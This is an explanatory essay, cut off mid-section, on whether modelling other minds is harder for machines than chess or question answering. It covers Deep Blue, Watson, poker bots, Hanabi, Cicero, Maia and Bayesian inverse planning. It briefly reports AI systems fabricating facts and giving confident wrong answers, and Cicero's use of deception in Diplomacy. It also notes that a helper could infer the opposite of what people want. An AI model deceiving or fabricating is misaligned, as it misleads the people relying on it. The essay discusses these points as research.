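# Is modelling other minds harder for machines than chess or question answering?

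## What is the claim, and what does "harder" mean?

Theory of mind, which psychologists also call mentalising, is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings to others and to predict their behaviour from them. People use it when they choose a present, bluff at cards or work out why a colleague has gone quiet, mostly without noticing any effort. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 and IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but programs still could not keep up an ordinary conversation. Many writers concluded that understanding people is a separate and especially hard problem for machines, and that it would remain unsolved long after chess and quiz questions.

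The best-known image of this idea is the "landscape of human competence" that the roboticist Moravec (1998) described in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, where the high ground is whatever mattered longest for human survival. Arithmetic and rote memory lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and social interaction on the peaks, next to walking and hand-eye coordination. Computer performance rises over this landscape like floodwater. Moravec thought the water had reached the foothills by 1998 and expected it to cover the peaks within another half century.

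The strongest case for the claim has four parts. First, another person's mind can't be observed directly the way a chess position can, and that person may also be guessing at your thoughts. Second, primates with demanding group lives seem to have evolved large brains to cope with them (the social brain hypothesis), which suggests that modelling other minds takes a lot of computation. Third, people read faces and voices using cues that nobody can state as rules, so a programmer can't write those rules into a program. Fourth, people differ, so knowledge of people in general isn't enough to predict what a particular person will do. If all of this is right, skill at chess does not help a machine model people.

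### Sally, Anne and the marble

Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Where will Sally look for it when she comes back?

Sally will look in the basket because she believes the marble is still there. To predict this, an observer has to separate what Sally believes from where the marble actually is. Psychologists like to use false beliefs because, if Anne had left the marble alone, an observer with no notion of beliefs could have predicted Sally's choice from the marble's location. A test built on such a story is called a false-belief task. According to the 2023 Discover magazine article *Have AI Language Models Achieved Theory of Mind?*, researchers first used the Sally and Anne version in 1985, with autistic children.

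The same story shows how attributions nest. "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" contains one mental state and is first order. "Anne knows that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" is second order, and "Sally's mother suspects that Anne knows that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" is third order. (Some writers also count the thought of whoever makes the attribution, which raises every number by one.) In practice, people use only a few levels. *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) reviews work on a negotiation game called Coloured Trails, where the benefit of deeper nesting drops off after three levels. In games with complicated pay-offs, people sometimes have trouble with the second level.

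Passing a false-belief task is only a small part of the skill. Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mind the gap* that a child who passes may still not grasp that someone can feel one thing and pretend to feel another. Nobody supposes that children learn about minds by hearing the marble story repeatedly. In daily life, people do something closer to social modelling, which means using all available evidence to build and update a working picture of particular people and their relations, in order to predict them or act with them.

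Behaving as if one understands a mind is also different from understanding it. Van der Meulen and colleagues give the example of opening a door for a coworker. You may have worked out what the coworker wants, or you may open doors out of habit, and an onlooker can't tell which. The same problem arises in practice with machines. One research group trained a simulated animal to leave food alone whenever a dominant animal could see it. The trained animal behaved as though it could take the other's point of view, but Aru and colleagues observe that it could have solved the task using only the dominant animal's distance and orientation, without any concept of seeing. They call such a solution a shortcut and add that human adults use shortcuts with each other too.

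### How language models learn

Most of the recent evidence comes from language models, which nobody trains on minds as such. Training has two main stages. In the first, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and its developers adjust its internal numbers to make the actual next piece slightly more probable. They repeat this over books, articles and websites that would take a thousand human lifetimes to read, according to *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (Frey and Osborne, 2023). In the second stage, called reinforcement learning, the developers reward the answers they prefer and adjust the model again. Multimodal models also train on images, video or sound, usually paired with text, so that they learn to connect a picture with the words that fit it.

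Novels, court reports and arguments on internet forums are full of people explaining one another's behaviour. Keeping track of what Sally believes helps a system continue the sentence "Sally came back and looked in the", but it also helps if the story was in its training data.

### Three senses of "harder"

Writers who say that modelling other minds is harder than chess may mean that the problem takes more resources to solve, that machines will solve it later, or that nobody can program a machine to do it at all. They often switch between these meanings, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

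In one sense, a problem is harder if a machine needs more computation, more data or better feedback to reach a given level of performance. The evidence would be mathematical results on how fast the computation needed grows with the size of the problem, and measurements of sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs. It would also matter whether anyone can supply a score to learn from, a point that Aru and colleagues stress. A program can learn Go by playing it, because the rules settle who has won. For recognising objects, there are large sets of suitable pictures and a clear goal. But they argue that no task unequivocally requires theory of mind, so nobody can train for it directly, and there may be no simple reward that would produce it. They conclude that it will be harder for machines than vision. However, their argument is mainly about agents that learn by reward in small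 simulated worlds, while a language model gets its feedback from text that people have already written.

Computing power is a cruder measure of difficulty. Moravec scaled up from the retina to estimate the whole human brain's computing power at about 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), compared with about 3 million for Deep Blue playing chess. The brain's estimated computing power is therefore about thirty times Deep Blue's, but we can't tell from this how much of the difference is used to model other people rather than to walk or see.

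In the timing sense, modelling other minds is harder if machines reach human level at it after they reach human level at chess and question answering. Checking this requires a fixed test, a group of people who have taken it, and the year in which a machine first matched them. The result is easy to misread because dates depend on effort as well as difficulty. According to Moravec, the computing power available to AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Chess, he says, was the great exception, because its prestige led computer companies to contribute their best machines. So machines reached human level at chess early partly because IBM and others paid for the work, while nobody sponsored a comparable contest in understanding other people.

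The last sense, impossibility, is ambiguous. "It cannot be programmed" may mean that no one can write down the rules, or that no machine can acquire the skill by any route. The difference hardly mattered while programmers wrote every rule by hand, but it matters a great deal once machines learn from examples. Frey and Osborne recall a Google team that in 2012 trained a network to recognise cat videos without ever telling it what a cat was. The inability to state a rule is therefore a good argument against hand-written programs but a weak one against trained systems. The second reading is stronger, and a single machine with the skill would refute it, but repeated failures would not prove it. Anyone who holds it therefore needs an argument from principle, for instance that understanding people takes a body.

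A problem can be hard in the sense of needing a lot of data and computing, and still be solved early. Machines needed a thousand lifetimes of reading to follow a story about a marble, which a child can do after a few years of family life. But the text was available, and several companies could afford the computers.

### A forecast that relied on the claim

Outside philosophy and robotics, Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies technology and work at Oxford, and his colleague Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, used the claim to estimate which jobs computers could take over. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), they argued that with enough data it was already largely possible to automate almost any task, unless it ran into one of three engineering bottlenecks: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, or social intelligence. The paper had 7,625 citations by August 2020, according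 to a submission to REF, the British assessment of university research.

Frey and Osborne used "social intelligence" to mean what people use in negotiation, persuasion and care. They wrote that machines still struggled to recognise natural emotion in real time, and that responding sensibly was even harder. Machines struggled even when the exchange was only typed text. The Loebner Prize had invited chat programs to convince judges they were human since 1990, and sophisticated programs had so far failed. Frey and Osborne attributed this largely to common-sense knowledge that people have but find hard to articulate. This is the argument from unstatable rules, but they used it to draw a conclusion about timing, that computers were unlikely to take over such work "over the next decade or two". They did not think it impossible, and discussed copying a whole human brain into software as one distant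 way to overcome the obstacle.

To get from there to numbers, they began with 70 occupations. Together with other machine-learning researchers they marked each one as automatable or not, and marked it automatable only if they thought computers could do all of its tasks. They then took nine scores for each occupation from O\*NET, a database of occupations built for the US Department of Labor. Four of these stood for social intelligence:

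- social perceptiveness (noticing how others react and understanding why)
- negotiation
- persuasion
- assisting and caring for others

A statistical model learned from the 70 examples how the nine scores were related to the marks. It computes a number *f* from an occupation's scores and converts it into a probability of automation, 1/(1 + e^−f), so a large positive *f* gives a probability near one. Frey and Osborne applied the model to 702 occupations and called an occupation high-risk if its probability was above 0.7. The high-risk occupations made up 47 percent of US employment.

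Average scores for social perceptiveness were 51 in low-risk occupations and 37 in high-risk ones, and for negotiation they were 44 and 30. Chief executives and actors came out fairly safe. Cashiers and telemarketers did not, even though they deal with people all day, because the authors judged that such work needs little social intelligence. They expected a first wave of automation in transport, offices and factories, then a slowdown until engineers overcame the creative and social bottlenecks, which would allow a second wave.

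This tells us little about the claim itself. When the authors trained the model on half of the 70 occupations and tested it on the other half, it scored 0.894 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the test measured agreement with their own marks, so the score shows only that their judgements were consistent with the nine variables. It cannot show that they were right about machines. They put the social bottleneck into the calculation as an assumption. They also estimated only what was technically possible and did not try to say how many jobs would actually be lost.

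In their 2023 reappraisal, Frey and Osborne gave up the part of their forecast about remote exchange. They wrote that social tasks they had considered safe from automation in 2013 were now exposed in many virtual settings, and that "if a task can be done remotely, it can also be automated". Walmart was already using AI to negotiate prices with some of its vendors, and they expected telemarketers, travel agents and call-centre operators to vanish. This was a substantial retreat, because in 2013 they had relied on typed conversation to show that computers fail at even simplified social tasks. On that point the forecast had failed within ten years, the short end of its "decade or two".

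They kept the claim about in-person interaction. Language models have no bodies, they wrote, and long-standing relationships that benefit from personal contact would stay with humans unless there were "significant leaps". They pointed to doctors, some of whom are much better than others at getting patients to take life-saving medicines, and to venture capitalists, who fell back on partners they already knew when the pandemic stopped face-to-face meetings. Firms would also hesitate to entrust important customers to a system that makes things up. Amazon, for example, had human account managers for brands like Nestlé and used AI for smaller contracts. In *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI*, a shorter piece from October of that year, Frey and Osborne (2023) went further and wrote that in-person interactions "cannot be replicated by machines". They gave no separate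 argument for calling this impossible.

Most of these reasons don't seem to be about other minds. Invented facts are a reliability problem that would worry a firm just as much in its accounts department. A preference for meeting in person is a fact about customers, who might still want to meet a human even if a machine could read them perfectly. The remaining possibility is that people in a room give off information that text doesn't capture, and that a machine without a body cannot pick it up or respond in kind.

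## Do chess and question answering require a model of another mind?

People who are good at chess or quizzes think about other people. A grandmaster prepares for a particular opponent, and a contestant who hears a cryptic clue asks what its writer meant. Deep Blue and Watson worked quite differently, so their victories don't count as early progress in modelling minds. For chess, a theorem explains why a different approach could work.

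### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue started from the position on the board and generated its own legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those replies, and so on, producing a branching tree of possible games. It could rarely follow a line to the end of the game, so it stopped partway and scored the positions it had reached, based on such things as the pieces left and the safety of each king. It then passed the scores back up the tree, keeping the highest score at its own turns and the lowest at the opponent's, because whatever helps one chess player hurts the other.

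Suppose a bishop move allows two replies, which lead to positions scored +3 and −2 for the machine, while a rook move allows replies scored +1 and 0. A procedure called minimax values each move by its worst outcome, so the bishop move is worth −2 and the rook move 0, and the machine moves the rook. It does so even if nine opponents in ten would overlook the reply that leads to −2.

The rest of the machine's strength came from speed and chess knowledge. Hoane and Hsu (2001), two of its builders, attributed its success to a search engine on a single chip, massive parallelism, deeper search along selected lines, a complex scoring function and a database of grandmaster games. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, put the machine's speed at 200 million positions a second and the human champion's at two.

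The only opponent in the search tree is an imaginary player who always finds the reply that Deep Blue's own scoring rates as worst for Deep Blue. This player has no habits or mistaken beliefs and never gets tired. IBM acknowledged that Deep Blue did not model its real opponent in a list of differences between Kasparov and Deep Blue on its website, which Yergin (2005) copied to a chess forum in *A Blast from the past*. According to the list, Kasparov was skilled at sensing an opponent's weaknesses, but Deep Blue could not evaluate them. It also could not change its way of playing unless its developers altered it between games.

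Kasparov complained that Deep Blue's software was aimed at his style, as the philosopher Colin Allen recalls in Robohub's *From disembodied bytes to robots that think and act like humans* (2014). If Kasparov was right, the engineers and the grandmaster who advised them had modelled him, and the machine received only the results. Kasparov himself tried to model his opponent. In the deciding game, which he lost, he relied on a guess about what the machine would play, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*.

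### How Watson found an answer

In *Jeopardy!*, three contestants hear a clue, the first to press a buzzer may answer, and a wrong answer costs money. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes how the Watson system answered a clue. It parsed the clue and looked for a word that gives the type of answer, such as "country" or "author". Then it searched a stored collection of encyclopedias, news reports and literary works, without access to the web, and extracted several hundred candidate answers. A quick filter cut these to about a hundred. Watson put each remaining candidate back into the clue, looked for passages that supported the resulting statement, and ran more than 50 scoring programs on the evidence.

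For the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", Watson retrieved a passage reporting that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. A program that counted shared words gave Ford and Nixon nearly the same score. Another program compared the logical structure of the two sentences and gave Nixon a higher score because he is the one pardoned in both. Other programs checked places and dates. For a clue about someone who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson's leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and it eliminated Thoreau because he was born in 1817.

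A statistical model then combined the scores, using weights learned from questions with known answers, to rank the candidate answers and estimate the probability that the top one was right. Watson pressed the buzzer only if this estimate was high enough. The process took two hours per question on a single processor, so IBM spread the work over 2,500 cores and cut the time to between three and five seconds. By 2010, Watson could attempt about 70 percent of clues and get about 85 percent of those right. An older IBM system, after a month's adaptation, had answered 13 percent of all clues correctly. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, recounts that Watson beat two human champions in January 2011.

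Some clues do seem to call for another person's point of view. In one, from the category "Lincoln Blogs", Lincoln complains that Secretary Chase has just submitted something for the third time, and adds that this time he is accepting it. The answer is a resignation. A human contestant may picture an exasperated president, but a machine might only need to find texts that connect Chase and Lincoln with a resignation. No part of Watson's procedure represented what Lincoln, the clue's writer or a rival contestant believed.

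Watson did have a limited model of its rivals' behaviour. According to *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (2014), the team used thousands of old episodes to estimate how often contestants answer correctly, how they bet and which squares they pick. They put these profiles in a simulator to work out when Watson should buzz and how much it should wager. The profiles did not help Watson find the answers to clues.

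General-purpose language models have since replaced such systems, and by 2026 they answer ordinary quiz questions so well that researchers test them on expert and research-level problems instead. They can still give wrong answers confidently, a mistake that Watson's buzzer threshold was meant to prevent.

### Why a zero-sum game needs no model of the opponent

The right answer to a quiz question doesn't depend on what anyone else is thinking. But the value of a chess move depends on the opponent's reply, so it is surprising that Deep Blue could play Kasparov without modelling his mind.

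It could do so because chess is a zero-sum game, which means that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that every finite game of this kind between two players has a value *v*. One player can secure at least *v* on average, whatever the opponent does, and the opponent can prevent that player from averaging more. Let *A* be the table of pay-offs to the first player, and let *x* and *y* be the probabilities with which the two players choose their moves. Then

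max over *x* of min over *y* of *xAy* = min over *y* of max over *x* of *xAy* = *v*.

The left-hand side is what a player can guarantee even against an opponent who knows the strategy *x* in advance and gives the most damaging reply.

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through by hand. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, then on average rock earns *s* − *p*, paper earns *r* − *s*, and scissors earns *p* − *r*. These add up to zero, so someone who plays each move at random a third of the time averages zero whatever probabilities the opponent uses.

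Against an opponent who always plays rock, the safe one-third strategy still averages zero, while paper would win every time. A player who models the opponent can therefore win more in a zero-sum game, but acting on the model gives up the guarantee, because the opponent may have played rock ten times to set a trap. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made a related objection in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He saw no reason to suppose that von Neumann's kind of play is the best policy against an opponent as limited as oneself.

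In chess, both players see the whole board, so neither needs to randomise, and in principle every position has a correct move. But the tree of possible moves is far too large to search completely, so Deep Blue could only approximate the correct move, and how well it did so depended on its search and its scoring of positions. It could improve by searching more and scoring positions better, neither of which required any information about Kasparov.

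Von Neumann sharply distinguished chess from dealing with people. The mathematician Jacob Bronowski recalled a wartime taxi ride on which von Neumann told him that chess is not a game but "a well-defined form of computation". Real life, von Neumann said, consists of bluffing and of asking "what is the other man going to think I mean to do". According to Today in Science History's *Bluff Quotes*, the passage comes from Bronowski's *The Ascent of Man*, and the wording is probably Bronowski's recollection rather than verbatim.

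Most dealings between people also differ from chess in that the people are not opponents, which limits the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey's comparison of social life with chess. Suppose two friends trying to find each other in a city must each go to place A or place B without talking first, and each gets 1 point if they meet and nothing if they don't. A program can be trained for this by self-play, in which it plays with copies of itself. At first it chooses at random. If it happens to go to A slightly more often, going to A earns slightly more points, so it goes there more often still, and soon it always goes to A and meets its copy. Its training score is then perfect, but it will score zero with the people in this city if they always go to B.

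More training would not help, because nothing in the rules favours one place over the other. The program could toss a coin, which guarantees an average of half a point with any partner, but it could get a full point by knowing where people go. In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, every optimal strategy gives the same guarantee against any opponent, so it doesn't matter which one self-play finds. The psychologist Colman goes further and writes that persuasive formal solutions exist only for strictly competitive games between two players, and that real interactions are seldom of that kind.

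### Poker, Hanabi and Diplomacy

Von Neumann gave bluffing as an example of what makes real life different from chess, yet a poker player can calculate how often to bluff. Suppose the pot holds $100 on the last round, and a player who has either a sure winner or nothing bets another $100. The opponent must pay $100 for a chance to win $200. If one in three of these bets is a bluff, calling wins $200 a third of the time and loses $100 the rest of the time, which averages zero, the same as folding. The one-in-three figure comes from the sizes of the bet and the pot, so it would be the same against a nervous opponent or a calm one.

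The computer scientists Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm scaled this idea up in Libratus, which they described in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018). The program played a simplified version of poker against itself, tracked how much better each alternative action would have done (its "regret"), and shifted towards the actions with the most regret. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of such play approaches an optimal strategy. Libratus then beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. It calculated which cards each side might hold, given the betting, but it did not build profiles of its opponents to exploit them. Overnight, it repaired weaknesses in its own strategy by working out better responses to bet sizes that the professionals had used but its simplified game had left out.

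Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, won at six-player poker (*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, 2019), where von Neumann's guarantee no longer holds. A program can therefore do without models of individual players in some games that the theorem doesn't cover, at least when the players all compete and have little to gain from working together.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. Together they must lay out cards of each colour in order, and they can help one another only with a limited number of hints about colour or number. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2020) proposed the game as a test for machines because a good player asks why a partner gave a particular hint at that moment.

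In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) tested Hanabi agents trained by self-play. The agents averaged about 24 points out of 25 with copies of themselves, but below 3 with agents from separate training runs. Each run had developed its own code, in which a hint about red, say, might mean that the partner should discard a certain card. To stop such codes from working, the researchers shuffled the names of the colours between partners during training. Agents from separate runs then scored about 22 together, and the new agents also did better with human partners in a small preliminary test.

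The same paper illustrates the remedy with a game of ten levers. Two strangers win only if they pull the same lever. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. A program trained by self-play settles on one of the nine, and a program from another run will probably have settled on a different one. A sensible stranger pulls the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that stands out. This takes some thought about what a partner could work out, but no knowledge of people. In the game with places A and B, no option stands out, so a program has to learn what people do.

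Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, make unenforceable promises, and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied it without the negotiation in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*. In a two-player version, their program reached superhuman level by self-play alone. In the full seven-player game, self-play led to a style that did not fit with that of programs trained on human games. The two versions have almost the same rules, so comparing them is close to a controlled test of the theoretical contrast, and the results match the theory.

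Meta's researchers built Cicero to play the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) describes how it joins a language model to a planning program. The planner started from a model of how people play and predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversation so far. It then chose moves that did well against these predictions while staying close to how people play. It used its plan to derive an "intent", meaning the moves it planned for itself and for the person it was writing to, and the language model wrote a message to match. Other programs filtered out messages that were nonsensical or strategically unwise. The language model had trained on nearly 13 million messages from about 40,000 games people had played online.

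Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8 percent, more than double its opponents' average, and it ranked in the top tenth of players with more than one game. Unlike Deep Blue, it explicitly estimated what the other players intended to do and revised the estimate as they talked. But its success may owe less to the talking than its design suggests. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran about two dozen further games with people and found that Cicero won through strategy but was limited at persuasion and deception.

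### Predicting a chess player

One can also compare the two problems within chess, by asking a program for the best move in a position or for the move that a particular kind of player will make. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, studied the prediction problem using games from Lichess, a free chess website. For their test, they drew 10,000 games from each of nine levels of player rating. They excluded opening moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made in the last seconds on the clock.

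Stockfish, then the computer world champion, is a search program in the tradition of Deep Blue. It chose the same move as the human player between 33 and 41 percent of the time. Leela, an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaZero that learned by self-play, did so at most 46 percent of the time. Neither program was designed to predict human moves. Their choices matched because people often find good moves, especially when only one move makes sense.

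Limiting how far Stockfish could look ahead made it weaker but did not make it play more like a person. The strongest version predicted the moves of even fairly weak players better than the other Stockfish versions did. People and programs evidently make different mistakes, so a program that plays at a beginner's level is not a model of a beginner.

The researchers then built Maia, which has much the same kind of neural network as Leela but learned from human games. They trained nine versions, one for each skill level, on 12 million games each. The highest accuracy at predicting moves was 52.9 percent, and each version did best with players near the level it had learned from. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting blunders. When the researchers let Maia search ahead, as a strong chess program must, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

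Twelve million games are enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman play, whereas Maia, trained on the same number of human games, predicts people's moves correctly only about half the time. This doesn't show that predicting people is harder, in the sense of needing more data, because we don't know what the best possible score is. Two players of equal strength will often choose different moves in the same position, and one player may choose differently on different days, so no predictor could come near 100 percent.

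Part of the remaining error comes from differences between individuals. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, continued Maia's training on the games of single players who had each played at least 20,000. They had expected little gain, but accuracy rose by more than 4 percentage points on average. They could also identify a player from a pool of 400 in 98 percent of cases, given that player's moves from 100 games, by checking whose model predicted the moves best. The method also worked using only the player's mistakes.

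Few people leave a record of 20,000 games. According to *Mixture of Masters* (2026), the personalised models need about 5,000 games by a player to beat the general one. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports that a later system, Maia4All, can adjust to a new player with as few as 20 games by starting from known players who resemble them. Other successors improved the general model. Maia-2 covers all skill levels with a single network, and Maia-3 matches 57.1 percent of human moves according to *Amadeus* (2026), though possibly not on the same test as the earlier figures. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced Allie, which also models how long people ponder and when they resign.

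None of this shows that Maia has a theory of mind. It predicts a likely move directly from the board, with no built-in step for working out what the player wants or has missed. The usual score, the percentage of moves predicted correctly, can't settle the question either, and *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* criticises it for ignoring how much human choices vary. If people in some position castle 60 percent of the time and take a pawn 40 percent of the time, a program that assigns the moves those probabilities and one that gives castling a probability of 100 percent will both predict castling and score 60 percent.

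## What makes inferring another mind difficult in principle?

Maia predicts a chess move directly from the board position. Someone watching a stranger often reasons less directly, by asking what the stranger would have to want and believe for the behaviour to make sense. Cognitive scientists call this inverse planning, because a planner works from goals and beliefs to actions, while an observer who sees only the actions has to work backwards.

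### A walk past a food truck

A student leaves her office at lunchtime and sees a Korean food truck parked nearby. She can't see a second parking spot, which is behind a building. She walks past the truck towards the hidden spot. What does she want to eat, and what does she think is parked there?

For simplicity, suppose the student prefers either Korean or Lebanese food, and either believes a Lebanese truck is in the hidden spot or believes it isn't. The observer initially treats the four combinations as equally likely. The student walks on with probability 0.8 if she prefers Lebanese food and believes the truck is there. In every other case the probability is 0.1, since people sometimes walk on for no good reason.

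Under Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the starting probability of each case by the chance of the observed action in that case, then divides by the total of these products:

Pr(belief, desire | action) = Pr(action | belief, desire) × Pr(belief, desire) / Pr(action)

| She prefers | She believes the Lebanese truck is there | Starting probability | Chance of walking on | Probability after she walks on |
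|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanese | yes | 0.25 | 0.8 | 73% |
| Lebanese | no | 0.25 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Korean | yes | 0.25 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Korean | no | 0.25 | 0.1 | 9% |

The equal starting probabilities cancel, so the top row gets 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.8/1.1, or about 73 percent.

The observer can't work out the desire without also working out the belief. After the walk, the two "Lebanese" rows add up to 0.9/1.1, so there is an 82 percent chance that she prefers Lebanese food. If the observer then learns that she had heard the Lebanese truck wasn't coming, only the two "no" rows remain. They are equally likely, so the chance drops back to 50 percent and the walk is no longer evidence of her taste.

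### Do people reason this way?

In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) tested a larger version of this example, with three trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) but only two parking spots. Their model added beliefs to the approach that Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe had already applied to goals in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*. The program calculated numbers like 0.8 and 0.1, rather than taking them as given, by solving the student's planning problem. In that problem, each step slightly reduces her total reward, eating at a truck increases it according to how much she likes the food, and she updates her beliefs as she sees new parts of the campus. She usually, but not always, chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Each truck could have one of seven values to her, so the program compared 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 combinations of desires, together with a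 range of beliefs.

In one scene, the student walks past the Korean truck, sees the Lebanese truck behind the building and turns back to the Korean one. Both people and the program concluded that she most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find it behind the building, although the scene contains no Mexican truck.

Sixteen people rated the student's desires and beliefs in many such scenes. Their average ratings correlated with the program's at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When the researchers changed the program so that the student always knew where every truck was, the correlation for beliefs fell to 0.11.

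A later experiment, reported in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017), hid the food carts from the observers as well. People saw only the path someone took and had to work out from it which cart stood where. There were three carts in three places, and either of two carts might be closed, which made 24 possible situations. The program's answers again had a correlation of 0.91 with people's. The correlation was 0.61 for a rival program that used only patterns in the movement, such as heading towards a particular spot. In an experiment more like the original one, however, the movement patterns predicted people's judgements about beliefs as well as the full program did, though they were worse at predicting judgements about desires. A shortcut can therefore reproduce some human judgements even in a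 test designed to require more.

These correlations measure agreement with people, not accuracy. The hungry student is a shape on a screen with no favourite food, so nobody can say whether the observers read her correctly. The scenes are also very simple. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) reports that full inverse planning matched human judgements less well as the task became more complex, which suggests that people simplify when there is too much to consider.

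The researchers had also specified in advance that only trucks mattered, whereas a real student might be avoiding a former boyfriend or looking for a cash machine. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) addresses this by using a language model to propose possible explanations and actions, which inverse planning then weighs. The combination helped smaller language models in particular. The standard tests also leave out social context, even for actions people usually perform around others. The model in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) treats an action as something two people do together, and infers their relationship as well as their goals.

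### Many explanations fit the same behaviour

Inferring beliefs and desires from actions is difficult because a strong desire with a weak belief can produce the same action as a weak desire with a strong belief. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum call the inference "fundamentally ill-posed" for this reason. In their example, Harold walks to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably thought it was open, but he may have been almost sure it was closed and needed a book so badly that he went anyway.

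Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general result. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which measures how much the person wants each outcome, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes every bias and mistake. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*). For any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner would produce that behaviour from those wants.

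The student may love Lebanese food and be good at getting what she wants. She may instead hate it and be so bad at planning that she always does what she wants least. Or she may want nothing at all and just happen to walk that way. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because each explanation can be extended to cover everything she would ever do.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit the same data, also fails here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair of wants and planner that explains a person's behaviour must generate that behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The absurd explanations come close to this minimum. Saying that a person wants nothing and simply acts as she does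 adds almost nothing to a description of her behaviour. Reversing both the wants and the planner in a sensible explanation adds little more than two minus signs to its program.

A realistic explanation has to include more detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for a box of chocolates, and why the effect seems to be weaker for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is therefore longer than the absurd explanations, but they leave this step as a conjecture.

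Their theorem assumes an observer who already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, and it shows that even this knowledge leaves open what the person wants. This matters a great deal for a machine that is supposed to help people, since it could predict everything they do and still pursue the opposite of what they want. It matters much less for a machine that only has to predict their behaviour. A chess program doesn't have this problem, because the rules define what counts as winning.

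The limit also applies to human observers, yet they often agree about one another's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what behaviour is roughly sensible, and can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone. A machine could start with similar assumptions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's program assumed that people act fairly efficiently, which caused trouble in some scenes. In five of their 78 scenes, the student took a detour that no desire or belief could explain, and these scenes produced most of the largest disagreements between the program and the human observers.

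Language models may instead pick up many of the assumptions by learning to reproduce people's judgements of one another's motives, since those judgements rely on them. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because somebody still has to assume that the judgements are worth trusting, but most people would be happy to assume that.

### Ten people and 35 trillion networks

Social life usually involves more than one other person. If each pair of people can either be friends or not, a group of four has 64 possible friendship networks. A group of ten has 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and so 2^45 possible networks, or about 35 trillion.

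Nested beliefs also multiply. Suppose one of the ten has been offered a job elsewhere. There are ten questions of the form "does Ann know?", 90 of the form "does Ann think that Bob knows?" and 810 of the form "does Ann think that Bob thinks that Carol knows?", even leaving out people's thoughts about their own thoughts.

A problem can have an enormous number of possibilities and still be easy to solve, so large numbers like these don't prove difficulty. Fraenkel (2006) makes this point with nim, a game in which players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. Even a moderately large game of nim has more possible moves than chess. Yet with two heaps, a player who makes them equal and then copies each of the opponent's moves in the other heap is certain to win, however large the heaps are. A similarly simple rule works for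 any number of heaps.

Friendship networks also have structure that an observer can use. For ten people in an office, 45 yes-or-no answers, one for each pair, are enough to pick out the right network from 35 trillion. A newcomer needs fewer, because friends of friends tend to be friends. If this always held, the office would divide into separate circles, and there are only 115,975 ways to divide ten people into circles. Real offices have exceptions, but someone who starts by assuming circles and then notes the exceptions will still learn who is friends with whom much faster than someone who considers every pair separately.

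### What the complexity theorems prove

Fraenkel does think chess is hard, but for a better reason than the number of moves. Complexity theorists study how fast the work grows as a problem gets bigger, so they consider chess on boards of any size, with *n* squares along each side. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein stated their 1981 result in their paper's title, *Computing a perfect strategy for nxn chess requires time exponential in n*. Deciding whether White can force a win is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time.

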